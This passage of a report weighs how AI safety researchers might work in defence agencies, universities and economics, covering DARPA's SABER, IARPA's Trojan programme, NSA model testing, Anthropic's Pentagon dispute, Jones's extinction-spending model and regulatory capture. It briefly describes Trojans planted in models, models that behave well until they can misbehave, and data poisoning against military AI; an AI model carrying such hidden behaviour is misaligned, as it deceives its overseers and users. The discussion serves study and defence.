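A research programme manager chooses a problem, pays outside teams to work on it and decides how to judge their work. Nathaniel Bastian does this at DARPA. At IARPA, the equivalent for the intelligence agencies, Kristopher Reese managed a programme on Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and triggers later. Safety researchers worry about a related problem, models that behave well until they detect an opportunity to misbehave, so some of their methods might also work on Trojans.

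Test and evaluation specialists check whether the paid teams' methods work. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the Trojan programme, lists testers from NIST, Sandia National Laboratories, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A researcher can therefore do this job without joining an intelligence agency.

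A policy adviser drafts directives and contract rules. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. An adviser who had changed that clause would probably have affected military AI more than most engineers do.

A threat analyst works out what other states can do and what they might try, such as whether China could steal a particular model and how much it would gain. Knowing how people train and test models helps an analyst tell a real capability from a boast. Almost all of this work is secret, so outsiders can't tell how many analysts have a background in AI safety.

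Recruiters may be looking for skills other than those of safety researchers. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs the federal personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through a programme called Tech Force, but it doesn't mention alignment researchers.

### What has DARPA's research produced?

Bastian's programme, SABER, followed an earlier one called GARD, which developed defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems. GARD's public results include a testbed called Armory, which lets researchers test a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions (DARPA, 2021). GARD also improved an existing software toolbox that developers can use to attack and defend their own models. DARPA's Matt Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop (2024).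 GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024.

The handover of a tool to an office doesn't show that anyone used it on a real weapon. Bastian has since said that no well-developed capability exists for checking the AI systems already on the battlefield, which suggests that GARD's success was largely limited to the laboratory.

SABER is meant to fill that gap. DARPA lists several known attacks: corrupting a model's training data, putting a physical patch on an object so that a system misreads it, and stealing a model. Bastian wants to know how an enemy might combine them. AFCEA describes a plan with four months of preparation, followed by four exercises over nine months. The exercises set baselines for the attacking and defending teams and include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

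In February 2026 DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for SABER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The whole programme will cost more, because this contract covers only one contractor. If the preparation began with that contract, the first exercises would end around March 2027, so it is too early to expect results. DARPA will have good reason to classify the most important results, because a list of ways to defeat an army's vehicles would be useful to its enemies.

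### How does the June 2026 order work?

Trump's executive order created the classified tests of models' hacking ability and the voluntary early access to new models. Officials halted CAISI's public reports while they put the order into effect. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also directs the agencies that build the tests to set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models cross it and are therefore "covered frontier models".

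A company can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

Companies can refuse to hand over a model early, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). They may not learn the result, because agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". In a letter, Senator Budd interprets the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), but the order's text only has the director decide which models are covered and doesn't specify who decides about sharing.

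The agencies finished the rules for early access by August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see them. The Next Web reported that the tests and the threshold are classified but the rules are not. Classification alone therefore doesn't explain why the White House withheld the rules. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed rules, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

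The system may be less voluntary than the order suggests. A company that needs the government's goodwill may find a request hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He does not name the models or his sources. If he is right, the government is doing something close to licensing, even though the order disclaims licensing.

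### What a researcher gains and gives up

A safety researcher at the NSA might see models before release, with their safeguards off, and know where the government has set its threshold. The agency's access is growing. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wants "access to all the models", but would not say which companies were taking part (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

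Researchers in these agencies would lose most of their freedom to publish. AISI could publish its Mythos scores, but an NSA employee who publicly described the agency's own scores could go to prison. People who have had access to classified material normally have to submit related writing for government review before publishing it, even after they leave. A researcher who spends five years on such work may have little published work to show a university afterwards.

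There are good technical reasons for keeping the tests secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores meaningless, and detailed hacking tasks can teach attackers. But mistakes in a secret test are harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. If the government did this, a safety researcher at one of the centres could question the NSA's methods without working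 for the agency.

The order also sets up tests only for hacking ability, not for loss of control or help with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Defense One reports that the White House has told developers the programme won't include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A researcher who joins the NSA to work on loss of control may first have to persuade the agency to build a test for it.

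### The Frontier Security Institute

Researchers who don't want a security clearance can try to influence the same agencies from outside. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced a new Washington organisation called the Frontier Security Institute. The institute is meant to be a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions (Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026)). It planned to start with the security of advanced models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and how AI affects stability between states.

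The institute's executive director, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the US Navy, commanded a destroyer and later advised the defense secretary on China and technology security. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, has been acting commerce secretary. The research director, Aaron Frank, is a computational social scientist who worked at RAND. The announcement doesn't describe any of the institute's named leaders as an AI safety researcher. The Center for AI Safety has brought former insiders into a safety organisation, the reverse of placing safety researchers inside government. This is probably a quicker way to get a hearing at the Pentagon than sending a machine-learning researcher with no military contacts.

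Staff at the institute can publish without a government employer's permission, and a new president can't dismiss them. But they have no authority over any agency and no automatic right to see classified results. They also need officials to keep talking to them, which may make them careful about what they criticise. The institute's aims include helping agencies to "acquire, govern, and utilize" frontier AI, so anyone who objects to speeding up military AI may also object to working there.

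### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon and was cleared for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see directly how the military used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

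In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats implied both that Claude was a danger to national security and that it was essential.

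Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
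|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it | The risk was Hegseth's to judge |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems |

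In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and that the government had since abandoned most of its argument. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

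On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

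Defense One reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has been using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Pentagon may therefore object more to Anthropic's conditions than to its technology.

A safety researcher inside the Pentagon would have had far fewer ways to resist the "any lawful use" clause than Anthropic did. The company could refuse in public, sue and rely on revenue from its other customers, while an official who thought the clause was dangerous could argue against it in meetings or resign. Having worked at Anthropic may also be a handicap, as it apparently was for Collin Burns at CAISI. Under Katsas's reasoning, a model's refusal could also count as a military failure, so a tester might have to report refusals as defects even when a safety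 researcher would call them safeguards.

### Does making military AI safer mean more of it?

The main moral objection to this work is that if researchers make AI more reliable, armies will use it sooner and for more purposes. Official policy already links reliability with wider use. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

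A hypothetical example illustrates the objection. If a system causes one serious accident in every 1,000 uses and commanders use it 1,000 times a year, there is about one accident a year. If researchers then cut the rate to one in 4,000 and commanders use the system 3,000 times a year, accidents fall to 0.75 a year. If commanders use it 10,000 times, accidents rise to 2.5. The researchers' work reduces accidents only if use grows less than fourfold. This calculation leaves out deliberate harm, which a more reliable weapon may do more effectively.

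Anthropic's case gives the objection some support. The company refused to allow autonomous weapons mainly because it thought current models weren't reliable enough. Researchers who solved that problem would remove its main reason for refusing. It opposes mass surveillance more because of people's rights, so greater reliability would do little to address that concern.

The usual reply is that the military will use AI anyway, so the AI had better work. There is good evidence for the first claim. By 1 May 2026, about two months after Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to use models from eight other companies in classified systems, including xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini (Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026)). Fox News reported that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran.

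But the military also said that people made the final decisions in Iran. Commanders may still be unwilling to let AI choose targets alone, and if that is because AI is unreliable, making it more reliable could change their minds. The reply is therefore convincing for uses that are already routine, such as analysing intelligence, but much weaker for fully autonomous weapons.

A researcher who accepts this can use it to choose between jobs. Protecting models from theft is fairly easy to defend because it adds little to what an army can do with them. Attacking systems that are already in service, as SABER plans to, is also fairly easy to defend because the army is taking the risk of using them anyway. Improving an autonomous weapon that commanders don't yet trust is the hardest job to defend. Testing new systems before they enter service falls in between, and its value depends on whether a bad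 result can delay them.

Outsiders mostly can't tell whether safety testing inside defence agencies has any effect. They would need to know how many AI systems testers have examined, how many they have delayed or stopped, and how many accidents have happened in use. The Pentagon could publish those totals without naming a weapon or describing a flaw. If it doesn't, members of Congress on the defence and intelligence committees could ask for them in a closed hearing.

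## What can safety researchers do inside universities and economics departments?

Unlike researchers at an intelligence agency, professors can publish what they find, but they have no authority over companies or officials and usually work with the same models as everyone else.

### What a university post offers and costs

The best protection a university can give is tenure, a permanent post that a professor can lose only for serious reasons. A tenured economist can call a company's safety claims worthless and keep their job. But junior professors normally spend years publishing work that senior colleagues respect before they get tenure, and many university researchers work on short contracts and never get it.

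Universities also give safety researchers standing with governments and access to students. The best example is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's prospects, including the danger from advanced AI. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history, lists eight FHI researchers whom the UK Parliament invited to present their work. Several junior researchers went on secondment to advise the government on technology policy. FHI also paid for doctoral students and ran a two-year programme for young researchers. Jade Leung, later AISI's chief technology officer, belonged to FHI's AI governance group.

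Academics have to satisfy their discipline. In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. They did some work on less relevant topics because it brought in funding. Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, which limited whom FHI could hire. Later, even when FHI had plenty of money, it found it nearly impossible to hire a senior person whose subject belonged to a different faculty.

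Journals are also slow for a subject that changes every few months. Economists partly avoid the delay by putting drafts online. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who helped organise the main conference on advanced AI and the economy, gave this reason for publishing early: "There is some urgency to get things out" (quoted in DT Next).

Access to models is harder to improve, because a professor doesn't get early access like AISI's unless a company or government offers it. This matters less to an economist building a theory of wages than to someone studying how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company.

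### Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

In 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

Lack of money was not the cause. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and then froze hiring altogether.

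Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff once counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the day they could spend it, and jokingly adopted "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work. Bureaucracy also stopped FHI from extending a COVID-19 forecasting project to the whole world. Jan Kulveit, later first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, led the project and wanted the extension. A donor offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

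Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a less one-sided quarrel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, said FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without filing risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received. In August 2021 a senior researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

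Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world".

In January 2023, a 1996 email surfaced in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him the email played no part in FHI's closure. The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before it surfaced, but it may have left FHI with fewer defenders.

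According to Bostrom, Oxford's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered detailed questions with a general statement, so most of the record comes from FHI's side. FHI's admissions of its own mistakes are therefore more persuasive than its complaints. Sandberg, for example, writes, "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality".

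FHI's researchers were also less free than professors. Most had contracts of two or three years, and FHI renewed only about 30% of them. Short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but they also meant the faculty could end the institute by letting the last ones run out. The AI governance group avoided this by leaving Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

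Ough contrasted FHI with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which also studied how to do the most good but wrote in a more conventional academic style. GPI closed too, in 2025, according to its *History of GPI*. Publishing in respected journals did not keep it open, though it may have closed for different reasons than FHI.

### From scattered papers to a field

FHI was an early contributor to the economics of advanced AI. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working in a programme connected with FHI, produced the much-cited and often misunderstood estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an FHI intern, worked with the economist Philip Trammell on a model of economic growth and existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

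Separately, Richard Posner in 2004 and Jason Matheny in 2007 used the value that people place on their lives to argue for spending more to prevent catastrophes. Growth economists such as William Nordhaus asked whether AI could make the economy grow explosively. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main US network of academic economists, held a conference on AI in 2017. The resulting book, published in 2019, dealt mostly with narrow systems that did one task well.

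In March 2024 researchers met at a workshop at Asilomar in California to discuss transformative AI. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal then set out an agenda in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. They took their definition of the term from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and posed sixteen questions on subjects such as growth, inequality, political power and people's sense of purpose. Two of the questions concern safety: how to balance AI's economic benefits against risks that may include extinction, and how economists can help to align AI with what society wants. Korinek had a formal tie to the safety field, as he listed GovAI among his affiliations.

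The NBER held a conference on the economics of transformative AI at Stanford in September 2025. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that they asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that such AI exists. This was a clever way to recruit sceptics, because economists could work out the consequences of very capable AI without predicting that anyone would build it. It also means that a paper in the resulting book isn't evidence that its author expects transformative AI.

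The book has sixteen papers. In Pascual Restrepo's model, wages fall towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider how governments could raise money in such an economy, first by taxing consumption instead of wages and later by taxing autonomous AI systems. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton find that a country that imports AI from a monopolist can end up worse off even if the AI raises productivity. Benjamin Jones is more cautious about how quickly AI would advance discovery, because experiments, regulators and slow adoption would still hold it back.

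These papers address many of the problems for which *Gradual Disempowerment* found that nobody had a concrete plan. But the NBER does not allow policy recommendations, so the authors could compare taxes but not tell a government which one to adopt. Economists who want to change policy have to make their recommendations elsewhere.

By 2026 work on the subject had spread beyond one conference. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas had published scenarios for US living standards that included human extinction, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti had modelled an economy in which tasks that AI can't yet do limit the growth from tasks it can do. Agrawal and colleagues name 28 of the book's authors, which is a lot for a new topic, but the specialism is still very small for a profession the size of economics.

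### Charles Jones's calculation

Only one of the sixteen papers, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), is mainly about human extinction. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, says the question first struck him as "too open-ended" for standard economics. He made it manageable by treating extinction like any other risk of death.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones points out that the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

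His model has one typical person who stands for the whole country. Every year for ten years, this person divides an income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of the ten years there is a single chance that AI kills everyone. If it doesn't, the person lives out a normal life. These are the main assumptions:

| Assumption | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% |
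| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years |
| Value of the average person's remaining life | 180 years of average consumption |
| Value placed on future generations | None |

A rough version of the calculation needs only three cautious guesses. Suppose that raising safety spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying that sensitivity (0.01) by the risk (0.01) and the value of life (180) gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

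The full version also allows for diminishing returns. When the risk arrives, the average person is ten years older and has about 30 years left instead of 40. Jones therefore takes a quarter off the value of life and discounts the rest by 1% a year, which leaves about 122 years of consumption. The removable risk is 0.5%, so the person would give up about 61% of one year's income to remove it (0.005 × 122 = 0.61).

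The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar reduces the risk by exactly as much as it is worth. If *s* is the share of GDP spent each year, the baseline numbers give

*e*^(6.93*s*) = 4.23 × (1 − *s*)².

The left side grows as the easiest reductions in risk run out, while the right side shrinks because people value each remaining dollar of consumption more as they give up more. Both sides are about 3 when *s* is 0.158, so Jones's answer is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

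Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

### An apparent mistake in the units

The 15.8% figure is too high for a selfish person. Spending that share of income for ten years costs about 158% of one year's income. It reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 41% of one year's income at the value of life Jones uses.

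The March 2025 version of the paper seems to use inconsistent units of time. Its equation includes the benefit of ten years' spending but subtracts the cost of only one year's. The rough calculation has the same problem.

If we count all ten years' costs and keep everything else the same, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk falls to zero, and it stays there until the risk reaches about 2.4%. It is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and Jones's original 15.8% at a 10% risk. If the person also values one future generation as large as the present one, even a 1% risk justifies spending about 2.7% of GDP.

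Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates weren't limited to the next ten years, but anyone who thinks the risk is that high over ten years still has a selfish reason to spend a great deal on reducing it. His claim that a 1% risk is enough no longer holds after the correction. Agrawal and colleagues repeat the baseline figure of about 16% in their introduction and call the analysis rigorous, so readers should be careful before quoting that figure to a minister.

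### What the model adds and leaves out

Even with the correction, Jones's approach improves the safety debate. Many arguments for reducing existential risk rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and a voter who isn't moved by future people can ignore these arguments. Jones's argument relies only on people wanting to stay alive. Shulman and Thornley argue similarly in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophes. A finance ministry can use this kind of argument because it already values lives this way when it assesses roads and medicines.

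The model also makes disagreements more precise. A critic has to say whether the risk is below 2.4%, or whether money would remove less of it than Jones assumes. The second question is harder because nobody has measured what spending a year's GDP on AI safety would achieve, and Jones's 50% is an assumption. The model doesn't cover what to buy either, or whether there are enough capable researchers to spend even 1% of GDP well.

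Jones's model leaves out competition between AI companies. He recognises that companies impose risks on everyone else and that, without intervention, the result is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but does not answer. The model also covers only death. A future in which everyone survives but people lose control of their economies and governments counts as a complete success, so the model cannot be used to assess gradual disempowerment.

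The same methods can also produce answers that safety researchers dislike, and those who bring questions to economists have to be prepared for that. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI also reduced ordinary mortality, people might accept a fairly large one-time risk of extinction to get it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell found that faster growth can sometimes be safer, because it gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

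### Should economists work on this at all?

In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker argues that economists should drop other work to work on AI. Becker left academic economics and now measures AI capabilities. He quotes a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham wants economists to treat this possibility with the same urgency as the Second World War or COVID-19.

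Becker's case rests on how little expert work exists. He says that METR, a research group that tests AI models, has to leave basic questions unanswered, and that an economist could quickly reach the frontier of this research. He wants randomised trials of how much AI helps with real technical work, and repeated surveys of technical workers' productivity. He also wants someone to work out which data would be most informative if AI companies agreed to share it. Economists know how to do all of this. Many of them prefer to study how existing AI affects ordinary jobs, which interests Becker less.

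Becker also says he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree with Cunningham. If he is right, tenure has not been enough to make them say so openly. Becker thinks speaking up is worth being taken for a crank, and that each professor who does it will make it easier for the next. But several of the people he considers most influential, including Cunningham and Aschenbrenner, have left academic economics or never entered it, which is evidence against the idea that a university is the best place to do this work.

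Chris Leong, a member of the AI safety community, thinks the new field is overrated. He accepts that economics has some useful ideas but says it pulls people towards conventional forecasts and has a poor record on advanced AI. He would rather fund projects in which economics is one discipline among several. He would have been keener five years earlier, but thinks there may now be too little time to build a field. Economists who expect slower progress will find this last argument unconvincing. If he is right about the timing, the two years of preparation and the junior professorship of this report's hypothetical economist would be a poor use of time.

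Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the harshest criticism. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he argues that economics students learn four habits that mislead them about future AI that can do what ambitious people do, such as found a company and run it for years.

Economists divide the economy into labour and capital, and count AI as capital even though it would behave more like a worker. They expect markets to settle at a stable price. Byrnes replies that extra workers create new demand, and that extra production makes products cheaper. AI that was both a worker and a product would do both, so more of it would lead to still more. Economists also use GDP to judge how much the world has changed, although a very cheap technology can transform life without adding much to GDP. They also study trade and forget that a much stronger party may prefer to take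 what it wants by force.

Economists disagreed among themselves in the replies. One professor of economics said the post matched his experience of colleagues who silently assume that AI will always be a tool. Another commenter answered that economists study growing markets all the time and that a market can be in balance today and much larger tomorrow. This commenter also thought shortages of chips and electricity could slow the feedback, but Byrnes expects AI companies to find ways around them fairly quickly.

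Others said that Byrnes had blamed the wrong cause. Most academics in every field doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, so economists' doubts may not come from their training in economics. Byrnes agreed that computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes, and said he would tone down the word "dumber" next time. He still believes that economics training contributes, but his evidence is conversations with economists and their writing. A survey of students before and after their economics courses would test the claim much better.

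The NBER book partly answers Byrnes. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh write about AI agents as independent participants in markets, and Restrepo lets machines replace people in nearly all the work that matters for growth, so these economists have clearly noticed that AI could be more than a tool. The book covers Byrnes's last point much less. Its contributors worry about companies and governments gaining too much power through AI, but an AI that takes power for itself appears mainly as Jones's 1%.

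### Has safety changed economics, or the reverse?

Safety ideas have changed what some economists study. Three established economists used Karnofsky's definition as the starting point of their research agenda. Jones cites Bostrom and thanks Toby Ord, another former FHI researcher, for comments. Economists mostly ignored human extinction, but an NBER book now includes a chapter on it. It is much less clear whether the typical economist's forecasts have changed, because the book's authors were told what to assume.

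Economics has in turn changed the safety field's ideas. Jones's model treats loss of control, the field's central fear, as a probability that falls when a country spends more. A budget official can use this framing, but it obscures whether anyone knows how to spend the money.

There is little sign so far that economics has changed the safety researchers themselves, because few of them have tried to become economists. Brynjolfsson and Jones were senior professors with established reputations when they took up the subject, and Korinek kept his chair in Virginia while working with GovAI. They could work on an unusual topic with less risk to their careers than a junior economist would face. A safety researcher without tenure may influence economics more quickly by helping a professor like Jones with technical assumptions, such as how much risk a given amount of spending could remove, than by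 joining a department.

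## Does working inside change people's judgement?

Anyone who takes a government job in AI will change their mind about some things, often for good reason. A researcher who joins AISI may learn that a rule they once favoured is unworkable, or that a danger they dismissed is real. But capture also changes people's minds, and the researcher may not notice the difference, because a captured official can sincerely believe they have learned something.

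Older theories explained capture by self-interest, with officials favouring an industry in return for money, jobs or political support. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that this account is incomplete because officials also absorb opinions from the people around them. He gives the example of a 1990s lawsuit over Citibank's late fees. During the case, the main US regulator of national banks proposed a rule that favoured Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

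That looks like capture, but Kwak concedes that it's hard to prove, because one can argue that freeing banks from fifty different state limits on fees would make credit cheaper. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say that capture occurs only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, so a company that persuades an official to adopt a good rule hasn't captured anyone. This definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts gave 14 different goals.

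### Four routes to capture

The hope of a later job is the most familiar way that working inside could change someone's judgement. Cédric O, a senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, helped to found the AI company Mistral after leaving government. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. His case shows that a person's position can change along with their employer. But the theory predicts favours done while in office, and his case doesn't show that he did Mistral any.

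Officials also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to the people who know most, but those people work for the dominant companies and have an interest in the answer. AISI's testers don't see how companies train their best models, so if a model behaves strangely they may have to rely on the developer's explanation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed real expertise with points that suited their employer. Hiring safety researchers should reduce this dependence, because they can tell more easily when an explanation is incomplete.

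Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for the influence that shared culture and status can have on regulators. According to ProMarket, he identified three kinds of people whose opinions regulators tend to adopt: those they see as part of their own group, those they consider of higher status, and those they know socially. An AISI tester might once have shared an office with the engineer whose model they are testing, and might admire the engineer's papers. If the engineer says a worrying result is harmless, the tester may be too quick to agree. The same tendencies could draw an official towards the opinions of the safety field or its philanthropic funders, and colleagues from that field would be the least likely to notice.

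Finally, a company can influence which questions officials ask. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, and several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that such announcements set the agenda for regulation. An official could impartially check whether a company had kept its promises without ever asking whether it had made the right ones.

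Another interviewee said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. This could be because technical staff have absorbed the industry's priorities or because they recognise rules that wouldn't work, and it isn't possible to tell which from an interview.

### What experts and news reports reveal

Wei and colleagues carried out their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

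Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, industry influence over academics in 10, control of information in nine, and status in seven. The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Some didn't consider it a major problem yet. Others expected it to become one once governments began enforcing rules, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. Most interviewees didn't think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

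Nothing in the interviews suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes among bank regulators. That is mildly reassuring, but the UK and US institutes were only a few months old at the time, and the interviews can't show how their staff have changed since.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 articles. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate and ways of avoiding existing law. Ten were revolving-door cases: six in the US, three in the UK and one in France. In four of the ten, an official still owned a stake in a company while in public office.

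The total of 249 doesn't measure how captured governments are, because it depends heavily on which articles were chosen. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had put together on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories, mostly published around AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the articles in the researchers' collection but in only 5% of the Reuters stories.

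The categories are also hard to apply. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome.

Expert interviews are good for learning which kinds of influence insiders worry about, and news reports document particular cases. But reporters rarely learn that a tester softened a paragraph, and experts may hear only rumours of it. Neither method compares what the same official did with and without a reason to please a company. Researchers have made that comparison in a few older fields.

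### Patent examiners and their future employers

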